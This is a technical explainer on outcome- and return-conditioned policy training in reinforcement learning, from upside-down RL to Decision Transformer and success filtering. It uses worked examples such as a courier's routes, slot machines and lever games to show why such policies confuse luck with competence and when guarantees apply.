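# Policies Conditioned on Good Outcomes: When They Learn Luck Instead of Competence

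## How a policy is trained to act as if it had succeeded

Outcome conditioning is a family of machine-learning methods that use records of earlier decisions to train a program to make new ones. A developer labels each record with its outcome, trains a model to predict the decision from the situation and the outcome, and then runs the model with a good outcome as an input. The methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from rewards, but they train the model by supervised learning, which means fitting it to examples with known answers. Researchers have applied the idea to Atari games, robot arms and language models, under half a dozen names.

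### Two parcels before noon

Suppose a courier firm sends out a van each morning with two parcels and scores one point for every parcel that arrives before noon. At the depot the driver takes either the ring road or the road through the centre, and makes smaller choices later. The firm has logs of 100 mornings.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The drivers took the ring road on 80 mornings and the centre on 20, so at the depot their policy gives the ring road a probability of 0.8 and the centre 0.2. It is called the *behaviour policy* because it produced the data, and it may well be a mixture of several people's habits. A *trajectory* is one morning's log of the situations the driver faced, the actions the driver took and the points that followed. The *return* is the sum of those points, here 0, 1 or 2.

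| Road | Mornings | Return 2 | Return 1 | Return 0 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 80 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Centre | 20 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 1.5 |

The *expected return* of a policy is its average return over repeated runs. For these drivers, it is 1.3 according to the log. Reinforcement learning usually aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. If the figures in the table are reliable, that policy is to take the centre road every day.

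### The recipe

Outcome conditioning goes about it indirectly.

1. Collect trajectories. Any policy will do as the source, including a poor or random one.
2. Label every action with the outcome that followed it. If a morning ended with two points, each decision in that morning's log gets the label 2. Many versions use only the reward still to come from that moment on.
3. Train a model to predict the action, given the situation and the label.
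4. Put the model to work with an outcome of one's choosing in the place of the label. This is the *target*.

In the third step the model pays a penalty for every action to which it gave a low probability. Write $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the situation and action at step $t$, and $g(\tau)$ for the return of trajectory $\tau$. The total penalty, in the notation of Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, is

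$$-\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t}\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g(\tau)).$$

This expression gives a morning that earned no points as much weight as one that earned two, so it doesn't reward the model for a high return. The model learns from the zero-point morning what drivers did on mornings that earned nothing. The preference for good results enters only in the fourth step, when someone types in 2 as the desired return.

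In a run with many steps, the target usually changes along the way. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) gave their model a command with two numbers, a desired return and the number of steps in which to get it. After each step, their program subtracted that step's reward from the first number and one from the second. The van would leave the depot with a target of 2, which would drop to 1 after an early first delivery. The paper's toy illustration has only three possible runs. The model takes one action when asked for one point within one step. It takes the other when asked for one point within two steps, because that action leads to a gain of two points and then a loss of one. With so few runs, training only requires finding the stretches of log that start in the given state and meet the command, and counting what fraction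 of them began with each action. A neural network replaces the counting when there are too many states to tabulate, or when no stretch of log matches the request exactly.

### Why people wanted this

Most reinforcement learning methods either estimate the value of actions, meaning the average return each leads to, or adjust the policy along the gradient of expected return. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, described such methods as unstable, sensitive to their settings and in need of a lot of data. Imitating experts is far easier to get working, but it requires expert demonstrations. They therefore treated any trajectory, even a mediocre one, as an expert demonstration of how to earn exactly the return it earned. The hope is that a model trained on trajectories with many different returns will learn what separates better performance from worse.

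This method can use every run for training, and each run supplies many examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) calculated that a single run of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million, since every pair of moments in the run defines a command that the run fulfilled. The training targets also stay fixed, because each is an action that a person or program actually took. In value-based methods, the model typically learns from its own earlier estimates, which change as it learns.

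Srivastava and colleagues somewhat defiantly quote what Barto and Dietterich wrote in 2004 about turning reinforcement learning into supervised learning: "In general, there is no way to do this." The early results did not quite refute that claim. Kumar and colleagues conceded that their method still performed significantly worse than the best conventional ones.

### What unlimited data would teach

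With unlimited logs and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern in them, the penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. The trained policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ is then the fraction of times drivers took action $a$, among all the occasions when a driver was in situation $s$ and the run ended in outcome $z$.

Let $\beta(a\mid s)$ be the behaviour policy, $P(z\mid s,a)$ the frequency with which $z$ followed action $a$ in situation $s$, and $P(z\mid s)$ the frequency with which $z$ followed from $s$ whatever the driver did. The probability that the driver takes $a$ *and* the run ends in $z$ can be written in two ways:

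$$P(z\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid s,z) \;=\; \beta(a\mid s)\,P(z\mid s,a).$$

Dividing by $P(z\mid s)$ gives Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a\mid s,z) \;=\; \beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(z\mid s,a)}{P(z\mid s)}.$$

The trained policy is the old policy with each action's probability reweighted by how often the outcome followed that action. An action becomes more likely if the outcome followed it more often than average, and less likely if the outcome followed it less often.

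The van scored two points on half the mornings it took the ring road, three quarters of the mornings it went through the centre, and 55% of mornings overall. With a target of 2, the probability of taking the ring road falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.73, and the probability of going through the centre rises from 0.2 to 0.27. If the driving after the depot stays the same, the expected return rises from 1.30 to 1.32. With a target of 1, the policy always takes the ring road, since no morning through the centre ended with exactly one point. A target of 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, because a quarter of the mornings on each route ended with no points.

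The formula also implies some limits. If the drivers never took a third road, its probability stays at zero, however good the road may be. $P(z\mid s,a)$ also depends on everything the drivers did afterwards, so a road can score badly because they tended to handle the later part of it badly. For an outcome that never occurred in the logs, such as a return of 3, the right-hand side is zero divided by zero. Schmidhuber hoped that a trained model would extrapolate to commands for more reward in less time than anything in its experience. It may, but that would depend on how the network happens to generalise, and the formula gives no reason to expect it.

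*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) points out that $P(z\mid s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ under a reward given whenever outcome $z$ occurs. The method therefore implicitly multiplies the old policy by a value, although its selling point was the absence of value estimates.

### Where the methods came from

Eysenbach and colleagues trace the same reweighting to older algorithms that imitate past actions in proportion to the reward that followed, such as reward-weighted regression. Several later papers credit relabelling to Kaelbling, who in 1993 reused experience gathered while pursuing one goal to learn about others.

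The modern family of methods dates from 2019, when Schmidhuber's report and its companion by Srivastava and colleagues introduced "upside-down reinforcement learning", so named because reward, which a model normally predicts, becomes an input. Kumar and colleagues arrived at reward-conditioned policies at about the same time. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used a place to reach, instead of a score, as the outcome. A robot arm that misses its goal still provides a good demonstration of how to reach the place where it ended up.

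*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) brought the approach wider attention. Its method puts returns, states and actions into one long sequence and trains a transformer, the architecture behind language models, to continue it. The desired return works like a prompt. In one demonstration, a model trained only on random walks through a graph produced shortest paths when prompted with the highest return. On a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks, where 100 marks expert performance, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for conservative Q-learning, a leading value-based method, and 46.4 for plain imitation of all the data. On the Atari game Qbert, however, the Decision Transformer scored about 15 and conservative Q-learning 104.

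In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) then gave these methods a common definition. An outcome can be any function of the trajectory, such as a return, a future state or a description of the task. An *outcome-conditioned policy* is trained to predict the action from the situation and that outcome. They also found that a plain two-layer network did about as well as the transformer if its size and the conditioning information were chosen carefully.

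### Keeping only the successes

The simplest outcome is a yes or a no. The firm could label each morning "yes" if both parcels arrived before noon and "no" otherwise, then train the policy on that label. In use, the firm will only ask for "yes", and with unlimited data the 45 unsuccessful mornings don't affect how the policy responds to that request. The firm can therefore delete them, drop the label and train the policy to imitate the other 55 mornings. Of those, 40 went by the ring road, which is 0.73 again. Filtering for successes is therefore outcome conditioning with a yes-or-no outcome.

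Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this *success conditioning* and states its rule as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". Schmidhuber's report already described a version of this, in which a second network takes no commands and learns only from successful trials.

With limited data, training on all runs with outcome labels can give different results from training on successes alone. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that poor runs may help a model generalise to good ones, which is a reason to keep them. But *LEAF* (2026) reports a robotics experiment in which labelled failures still hurt performance on familiar tasks, at least at the scale tested. The experiment added "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure" to a robot's instructions during training and then always prompted with success. After 30,000 training steps,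 the policy trained on both kinds of run scored 2 and 5 on the benchmark's two measures for familiar tasks, against 9 and 14 for a policy trained on successes alone. On unfamiliar tasks, the results were mixed and both policies scored low.

Filtering is by far the most common form today. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a standard way to train language-model agents, in which developers generate several attempts at each task, keep those that solved it, and train on them. In *Marathoner* (2026), the behaviour policy was a larger language model than the one being trained. Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks in three software set-ups, and Qwen3.5-9B then learned from the 40,820 attempts that succeeded.

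Other current systems keep the conditioning explicit. Physical Intelligence (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, trained robots to fold laundry and make espresso with a policy conditioned on *advantage*, an estimate of how much better an action is than the usual choice. For language models, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, replace the return with a written comment and condition the policy on a favourable comment when they use it. Their policy follows the same Bayes formula. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats feedback-conditioned modelling as a separate category.

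### Brought about, or came along with

On 40 of the 55 good mornings, the drivers took the ring road, so a policy that imitates those mornings will mostly take it too, even though it is the worse of the two roads. The ring road accounts for most of the successes because the drivers used it so often, and half of the mornings they used it went well anyway.

Some developers who filter for successes clearly recognize that a run can succeed by luck or despite some of its steps. *EvoCUA* (2026), a model that operates a computer, was trained on successful runs in which a judge model had masked out redundant steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* uses a second model to mark which steps are worth learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) sampled four answers to each question and favoured questions on which the retained answers agreed, to guard against "a lucky guess".

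Luck matters less when the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and these methods became known for their performance in conditions close to that. According to *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), earlier work on learning from fixed logs mainly used deterministic environments such as simulated locomotion, or nearly deterministic ones such as Atari. In other environments, a good outcome depends on both choices and luck, and a policy that copies the choices, as Russo puts it, "cannot re-create the luck". The label on a trajectory does not separate the two. If a driver took the ring road, the lights were green, and both parcels arrived by eleven, the label does not show whether taking the ring road caused that outcome.

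## What the trained policy does when outcomes depend on chance

The effect of luck is easier to see in a game with fixed odds than in the courier firm's log, because anyone can calculate each action's expected return and compare it with a trained policy's choices.

### Two slot machines and a sure point

*You Can't Count on Luck* describes a one-move game. The player can take a sure point, play a small slot machine that gives 1 or −6 points, or play a big one that gives 5 or −15. On each machine, the two results are equally likely. The small machine loses 2.5 points per play on average and the big one loses 5, so a sensible player always takes the sure point.

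The behaviour policy picks each action a third of the time. With exactly average luck, 600 runs come out like this:

| Action | Return 5 | Return 1 | Return −6 | Return −15 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big machine | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | −5 |
| Small machine | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Sure point | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a developer trains an outcome-conditioned policy on these runs and asks it for a return of 1. In the data, 300 runs ended with that return, 200 from the sure point and 100 from the small machine. The policy copies those proportions, so it plays the small machine a third of the time. Its average return is

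$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1\approx-0.17.$$

It loses points in a game where anybody can earn one every time.

Asking for a return of 5 is worse. All 100 runs with that return came from the big machine, so the policy always plays it and loses 5 points per play on average. The random behaviour policy lost only about 2.2. With a target of −6, the policy always plays the small machine and loses 2.5 points on average, so asking for −6 gives a better average result than asking for 5.

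Filtering for any positive return does not solve this either. It keeps 400 runs, half from the guaranteed point and a quarter from each machine, and a policy that imitates them loses about 1.4 points per run on average.

### Why more data changes nothing

Collecting more runs would not fix this. If the developer collects six million runs instead of 600, about three million will score 1, two million from the sure point and one million from the small machine. More data or a larger network would only bring the model's probabilities closer to two thirds and one third, which are the wrong values.

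In the *You Can't Count on Luck* experiment, a return-conditioned transformer trained on 100,000 steps of random play averaged −0.02 at best, which is near the predicted −0.17 given the spread between training runs. Conservative Q-learning scored the full 1 point. According to the paper's project page, more training data did not improve the return-conditioned policy.

A different mix of actions in the data would change the answer. Suppose the behaviour policy had played the small machine 90% of the time and split the rest between the other two actions. Half of the small machine's runs would still end with 1, but they would now make up 90% of all runs ending with 1. A policy asked for 1 would therefore play the small machine 90% of the time and lose about 2.15 points a go on average. The request and the odds are the same as before, but most of the successes now come from the small machine,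 as they did from the ring road in the courier's log.

The same weakness shows up in longer games, though less severely. The policy played Connect Four against an opponent that had a 20% chance of not using the rightmost column. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the return-conditioned policy averaged 0.80, because it sometimes played as if the opponent would avoid that column. In a version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, it averaged 0.57 out of a possible 1. Conservative Q-learning did better on the puzzle, with 0.70, but worse at Connect Four, with 0.61. Return conditioning is therefore not always the worse choice when outcomes depend on chance, even if chance keeps the policy from playing as well as it could.

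### Asking for a little too much

People who use these policies often set the target to the highest return in the data. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which this lowers the average return. One action pays 10 or −10 and the other pays 6 or 4, each with equal chance. Only the first action ever returned 10, so a policy with a target of 10 always takes it and averages 0, while the other action averages 5.

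In that example the better action falls well short of the target. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that it can miss by a hair and still disappear. Their behaviour policy chooses evenly between two actions. Action $a_1$ pays $1-\varepsilon$ for certain, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Action $a_2$ pays 1 with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise nothing. If someone asks for a return of exactly 1, Bayes' rule gives

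$$\pi(a_1\mid s,1)=0.5\times\frac{0}{0.5\,\varepsilon}=0.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the policy always turns down a guaranteed return of 0.99 for a 1% chance of a return of 1. Under the training penalty, returns are just separate labels, so 0.99 is as different from 1 as 0 is. A real network might treat nearby returns similarly and so do better than the formula predicts, but only by failing to fit the data exactly.

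A target of 0.99 would fix this example, since only $a_1$ ever produced that value. But whoever sets the target would need to know to choose 0.99, and in a more complicated task this means knowing roughly what the best policy can achieve before having it.

### When no target helps

In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, even a perfectly informed user can't find a good target. There are again two actions, each with a reward of 1 or 0. The good action gives a reward of 1 with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the bad one does so with probability $\varepsilon$. The behaviour policy chooses the good action with probability only $\varepsilon$.

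With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a log of 100 runs would contain 10 tries of the good action, of which 9 succeeded, and 90 tries of the bad action, of which 9 also succeeded. Because each action accounts for half of the successes, a policy conditioned on an outcome of 1 will choose each action half the time and average 0.5, while always choosing the good action would average 0.9. The only other outcome in the data is 0, and conditioning on it makes the policy choose the bad action about 99% of the time.

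Making the environment more predictable doesn't help if the good action becomes rarer in the data at the same rate. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the good action almost never fails and the bad one almost never succeeds, yet the policy still chooses each half the time. A guarantee for these policies therefore requires nearly deterministic outcomes and must also account for how often the desired outcome occurs in the data.

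*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the fault of return conditioning as a preference for actions with a high upper tail, meaning a chance of a very good result, over actions with a high average. That description fits the big slot machine and the gamble that pays 10 or −10, but not the even split, where both actions have the same best result. There, the policy still chooses the bad action only because it was so common in the data.

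The even split is a milder failure than the others. The behaviour policy earned 0.18 per run on average and the trained policy earns 0.5, so training improved it substantially, but not enough. Russo's explanation is that conditioning goes badly wrong when the definition of success differs from the real objective, and yields a cautious improvement when the two agree. They agree in a game that pays 1 or nothing, because the chance of getting 1 is the average return, but they differ in the slot-machine game, where the action with the best chance of scoring 5 can have the worst average.

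### A world in which the gamble always wins

In the runs that scored 5, the player always plays the big machine and it always pays 5. Playing it would be an excellent choice if it always did pay 5, but selecting runs by score left out the 100 in which the player lost 15 points.

A return-conditioned model is trained on those runs, but they are labeled −15, so they have effectively no influence on what it does when asked for a return of 5.

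The algebra shows where the error enters. Among the runs that ended in outcome $z$, the probability that the player in situation $s$ takes action $a$ and then reaches situation $s'$ is

$$P(a,s'\mid s,z)=\pi(a\mid s,z)\;P(s'\mid s,a,z).$$

The factor $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ is the trained policy, and $P(s'\mid s,a,z)$ describes how the environment behaved in the selected runs. In deployment, actions still follow $\pi(a\mid s,z)$, but the environment follows $P(s'\mid s,a)$. For the small machine and a target of 1, the probability of a win is 1 in the selected runs and 0.5 in deployment. The runs would be good examples to follow if the machine always behaved as it did in them.

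*You Can't Count on Luck* calls this "unrealistic dynamics". No policy could produce those runs in the real game, because no policy can play the small machine a third of the time and always finish with 1 point, so it makes little sense to treat them as an expert's demonstrations. The mismatch disappears if the label carries no information about how the environment's chance events turned out. Fixes that change the conditioning statistic rely on this.

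This can be dangerous in traffic. Villaflor and colleagues point out that the same maneuver can take a car safely through an intersection or cause a crash, depending on what the other drivers intend to do. The high-return runs are largely those in which the others gave way, so a policy asked for a high return will pull out as though other drivers always yield. Similarly, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that in two-player games, a high return in the data may only reflect the opponent's bad play.

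### Observing an outcome and bringing it about

Seeing someone open an umbrella is good evidence of rain, but opening one doesn't make it rain. Statisticians distinguish between observing an action and intervening to cause it, and the two require different calculations even when both use the same data.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the difference with a puzzle. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

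The model correctly predicts what happens when the expert chooses. It gives each box a probability of one half of being opened, and once the expert opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty. But when the model chooses a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it opens one at random and finds a frog half the time. After choosing, it still predicts a prize with certainty, because every box opened in the recordings contained one.

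Write $\theta$ for the box with the prize and $a$ for the box opened. The prediction from observing is

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=\sum_{\theta}P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta\mid a)=1,$$

and the prediction from intervening is

$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\sum_{\theta}P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12.$$

The notation $do(a)$ means that someone set the action without regard to $\theta$. The only change is that $P(\theta)$ replaces $P(\theta\mid a)$, because a random choice, unlike an expert's, gives no information about where the prize is.

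The right formula depends on how the recorded events came about, which the recordings don't show. If an assistant waited to see which box the player chose and then slipped the prize into it, the recordings would look exactly the same, but opening a box at random would win every time. Ortega and colleagues therefore argue that calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowing what caused what. They add that even a dataset containing every possible sequence would not solve this problem.

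The courier firm could easily have this problem. Suppose its drivers listened to the traffic report and took the centre road only when the report was good. The log would still show that both parcels arrived on time on 15 of those 20 mornings. But a policy that doesn't receive the report might send the van through the centre on any morning, and the 15-out-of-20 record would be a poor predictor of how those trips would go. The advice to take the centre every day would then be wrong, and so would any method that relied on the log's averages, including one that estimates the value of each road.

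### The target as false news

The slot-machine game has no expert with private knowledge. The behaviour policy played at random, so the averages in the log are correct, and a method that compares them will find the sure point. Return conditioning still fails, and Ortega and colleagues explain why in a remark on goals. Choosing a goal is an action by the user, but the model treats it as an observation, which gives it false information about whatever is hidden.

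The hidden variable here is the machine's next result. If the small machine settles that result before anyone touches it, with a win and a loss equally likely, then among the 300 runs with a return of 1, it was set to win in all 100 where the player used it and in about half of the 200 where the player took the sure point. That is about 200 of the 300 runs, so a request for 1 raises the model's implied probability of a winning machine from one half to two thirds. For the big machine, a request for 5 raises it from one half to certainty. The probabilities rise even though typing in a number gives the user no information about either machine.

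More detailed records would solve the courier's problem but not the slot machine's. If the firm logged the traffic report and gave it to the policy, the policy could base its choices on the same information as the drivers. Ortega and colleagues accept that the error is often negligible when the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden factor. With a slot machine, nothing observable before the play predicts the result, so there is no useful information to give the policy.

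### When the policy takes its own actions as evidence

In a run with many steps, a policy that remembers its earlier actions can make the mistake repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues tested this on a game with five levers, where the best lever gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which lever is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator knows these figures but not which lever is best, and tries to identify it over 20 pulls.

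If the imitator treats its own pulls as the expert's, each pull of lever 3 multiplies the odds that lever 3 is best, relative to any other given lever, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A failure to pay multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75, or one third, so a pull that pays nothing doubles them overall. If the imitator correctly treats the pull as an intervention, the pull itself provides no evidence, and the failure cuts the odds to a third of their previous value.

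The imitator settled on the wrong lever in two of the three runs where it treated its own pulls as evidence. In all three runs where it treated them as interventions, it ended up mostly pulling the best lever. These six runs only illustrate the arithmetic, which doesn't depend on them.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen in a language model. The model is asked about a research paper whose author it can't identify, and it guesses "Maxwell". That name is now part of the text the model continues from. In the human writing it learned from, people who named an author usually had a reason for doing so, so the model may go on to repeat its guess as an established fact.

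In another case, the hidden factor is the skill of whoever was playing. The player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always score 1, any sequence that starts with a heart scores 1 half the time, and every other sequence scores 0. The data comes from players who choose at random.

A random player who starts with a diamond has a one-in-four chance of making the next two choices correctly, while one who starts with a heart wins half the time. Two thirds of the winning runs therefore start with a heart, and a policy conditioned on winning starts with a heart two thirds of the time. After a diamond, the policy would always choose diamonds, because every winning run that began with a diamond continued that way. It wins two thirds of its games overall, but it would win every game if it always started with a diamond.

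The policy was reckless with the slot machines, but here it is too cautious. It avoids a plan that needs several good moves in a row because the players in the data usually failed to carry such plans out. Douglas and colleagues stress that neither this failure nor the one with the guessed author comes from poor prediction. A larger model trained on more of the same data would predict the players even better but still make the same choices, because the action that most likely preceded a win in the data is not necessarily the best one for winning.

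### The same problem in control as inference

Researchers met a close relative of the slot-machine problem in *control as inference*, a way of deriving reinforcement learning methods from the rules of probability. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, starts with an imaginary yes-or-no event at each step, $\mathcal{O}_t=1$, which means that the step was "optimal". Its probability grows exponentially with the reward:

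$$P(\mathcal{O}_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=\exp\big(r(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The method treats the exponential of a step's reward as the probability that the step was optimal. A positive reward would make this probability larger than 1, but subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward first prevents that. The method then computes how probable each action is, given that every step was optimal. This is in effect success conditioning with a random label, where a run's chance of counting as a success is proportional to the exponential of its return.

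For a single action followed by a chance payment $r$, the probability of success is proportional to the average of $\exp(r)$, written $\mathbb{E}[\exp(r)]$. The logarithm of that average serves as the action's score. Suppose one action pays a sure 2, and another pays 10 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. The sure payment scores $\log e^{2}=2$. The gamble scores

$$\log\left(0.1\,e^{10}+0.9\,e^{0}\right)\approx 7.7,$$

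although its average payment is only 1. If both actions were equally likely to begin with, the conditioned policy takes the gamble about 300 times as often as the sure 2.

Losses barely affect the score. If the gamble lost 1,000 points whenever it didn't pay 10, its average would drop to −899, but its score would still be 7.7 because $e^{-1000}$ adds practically nothing to the sum. The size of the units, however, can change which option the policy favors. If one point in the new units is worth ten of the old, the sure payment becomes 0.2 and the prize becomes 1. The gamble then scores about 0.16, so the policy slightly favors the sure payment. Rescaling the rewards for convenience may therefore also change how much risk the policy takes.

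In a longer run, the score of an action includes what comes later. With $V(s')$ as the score of the next situation, Levine obtains

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp V(s')\big].$$

One excellent possible next situation can dominate this expression, even if the others are terrible and more likely. Levine calls the resulting behaviour risk-seeking and traces it to the same cause as the winning slot machine. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of what the environment does next as well as those of the actions. In the example with a prize of 10, the gamble pays off 10% of the time in reality but more than 99.9% of the time after conditioning, as if the player had some control over the outcome.

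The remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities at their true values and let only the policy change. The score then becomes

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],$$

with an ordinary average in place of the logarithm of an average of exponentials. If each action has only one possible result, the two formulas agree, which is why the problem doesn't arise in deterministic environments. In the example, the gamble now scores 1 and the sure payment 2. The policy still gambles 27% of the time, because this framework also rewards some randomness in the choice of action. Multiplying all the rewards by a larger number brings that share towards zero, whereas under exact conditioning it would make the policy gamble even more.

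Computing the ordinary average requires counting an action's bad results along with its good ones, and plain outcome conditioning has no step that does this. It learns which actions went with an outcome, but doesn't separately learn how the environment responds to them. For their driving policy, Villaflor and colleagues trained separate models of the driver's choices and the traffic, so that the car could search for a manoeuvre that still worked if the other drivers didn't give way.

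## Checking whether a task suits plain outcome conditioning

When actions have predictable results, plain outcome conditioning may be enough, without a separate model of the environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a theorem giving the conditions under which it is enough, and these conditions can be used as a checklist for a new task.

### Three conditions and a bound

The theorem covers runs of $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so no run can return more than $H$. It has three conditions:

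1. **The target occurs in the data.** From every starting situation, at least a share $\alpha$ of the behaviour policy's runs end with exactly the target return.
2. **Actions have predictable results.** Each action in each situation has one usual reward and one usual next situation, and the probability of anything else is at most $\varepsilon$.
3. **The target keeps up with the run.** After each step, the user or program subtracts the reward just received from the target.

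With unlimited data, the policy's expected return then falls short of the target by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

One factor of $H$ appears because a surprise can happen at any step, and the other because a surprise can lower the total reward by up to $H$ points. The $1/\alpha$ comes from selecting runs that hit the target. If only 1% of runs hit it and luck affects 1% of runs, every success in the data could be due to luck.

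The paper's simplest example has only one action, which gives 1 point with probability $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. A policy conditioned on getting 1 point gets $\varepsilon$ on average, so it falls short by $1-\varepsilon$. The target occurs in a share $\alpha=\varepsilon$ of the runs, so the formula's upper limit on the shortfall is $1+2\varepsilon$. The actual shortfall and the limit are nearly equal for small $\varepsilon$, so no proof could tighten the formula much in general.

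### Putting numbers in

Suppose a run has 10 steps, a tenth of the runs hit the target, and one action in 100 has an unusual result. The bound is then 0.01 × 12 × 100 = 12, which guarantees nothing because no run can return more than 10. If only one action in 10,000 has an unusual result, the bound falls to 0.12, which is a useful guarantee. But if, in addition, only one run in 1,000 reaches the target because it is set so high, the bound rises back to about 10.

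The limit on surprises is much stricter for long runs. With 1,000 steps and $\alpha=0.1$, surprises must occur less than once per 120,000 actions to keep the bound below a tenth of the maximum return.

The courier firm is nowhere near this. If traffic caused all the late parcels and each delivery counts as one step, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.25, because the ring road yielded fewer than two points on half the mornings it was used. For a target of 2, $\alpha=0.55$ and the bound comes to 3.8 points, although the maximum score is 2. The policy may still do well, since the bound describes the worst case, but the firm has no guarantee and would have to test the policy.

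A small shortfall also means little if the target is low. A policy given a target of 3 points may reliably earn 3 when 9 were possible. If the target is what the best policy would earn without any surprises, the gap to the best policy is at most $\varepsilon(1/\alpha+3)H^2$.

In a fully deterministic task, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the guarantee is exact. If the target from each starting situation is the best return achievable from there, and that return appears in the data, however rarely, the policy earns as much as the best possible policy. The starting situation may be random, because the policy observes it before acting. A robot arm task in which the parts start in a different place each time can therefore meet the condition, as long as the arm and the parts move predictably.

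Anyone with the logs can estimate $\alpha$ by counting. Estimating $\varepsilon$ is harder, because logs rarely contain the same action taken twice in exactly the same situation. With a simulator, a developer can replay the actions of a good run many times from the same start. If the return varies between replays, luck affected it.

### When the target is too rare to learn from

The exact guarantee assumes unlimited data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a deterministic example in which the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the run.

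Imagine a game of 20 steps. The player goes left or right on the first step, then presses one of two buttons on each of the remaining 19. One button earns 1 point on the left or half a point on the right, and lets the player continue. On both sides, pressing the other button stops the player from earning any more points. Going left is better, because a perfect player earns 19 points there and only 9.5 on the right.

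The behaviour policy goes left half the time. It presses the scoring button 10% of the time on the left and 50% of the time on the right. Reaching 5 points takes five correct presses on the left, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000, or ten on the right, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. A policy conditioned on 5 points will therefore go right about 99% of the time.

Asking for a score above 9.5 would fix this, since only the left side can produce one. But the behaviour policy scores 10 or more only about once in 20 billion runs. The number of runs needed grows like $10^{H/2}$, so every two extra steps multiply it by ten.

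*Dynamic programming*, the calculation behind value-based methods, avoids the problem by working backwards from the end of the run. In a deterministic task, the value of a situation is

$$V(s)=\max_a\big[r(s,a)+V(s')\big],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ and $s'$ is the situation it leads to. If chance affects the next situation, the average of $V(s')$ over the possible next situations takes its place.

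About 100 runs of the game would be enough. About 50 of them go left, and about five of those press the paying button at the first opportunity. These presses show that the button pays a point and leaves the player free to press again. The left side is therefore worth 1 point with one step to go, 2 with two, and 19 with nineteen. The calculation only needs examples of single steps, so no run has to include nineteen presses in a row.

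Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same weakness in neural networks trained on random-walk data to move a point across a plane to a goal in the centre. When a ring around the goal carried a penalty, hardly any run in the data had a positive return, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to achieve one. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, the policies did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning, a value-based method.

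However, value-based methods can have trouble with small datasets. On a task with a simulated hand and a pen, the Decision Transformer outperformed them when trained on only 25 human demonstrations. The value-based methods recovered when trained on 5,000 expert runs.

### Joining the good parts of different runs

Sometimes no run in the data succeeds from a given starting point, even though the runs together contain every step needed. Suppose the courier firm has a north depot and a south depot. Half the drivers from the north take a road that leads nowhere useful. The other half drive to a bridge, turn west and deliver nothing. Drivers from the south reach the same bridge, turn east and deliver a parcel. A van from the north should drive to the bridge and turn east.

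An outcome-conditioned policy can't learn this from the log, even with unlimited data. No run from the north ever earned a point, so the formula is undefined for a target of 1. With a target of 0, the policy drives to the bridge half the time. It earns nothing on the way, so its target is still 0 at the bridge, and it turns west like the other drivers who earned nothing. Breaking the rule by raising the target to 1 at the bridge would help, but the van would still take the useless road half the time. This change wouldn't help a Decision Transformer that conditions on the whole route, because no van that started in the north ever turned east.

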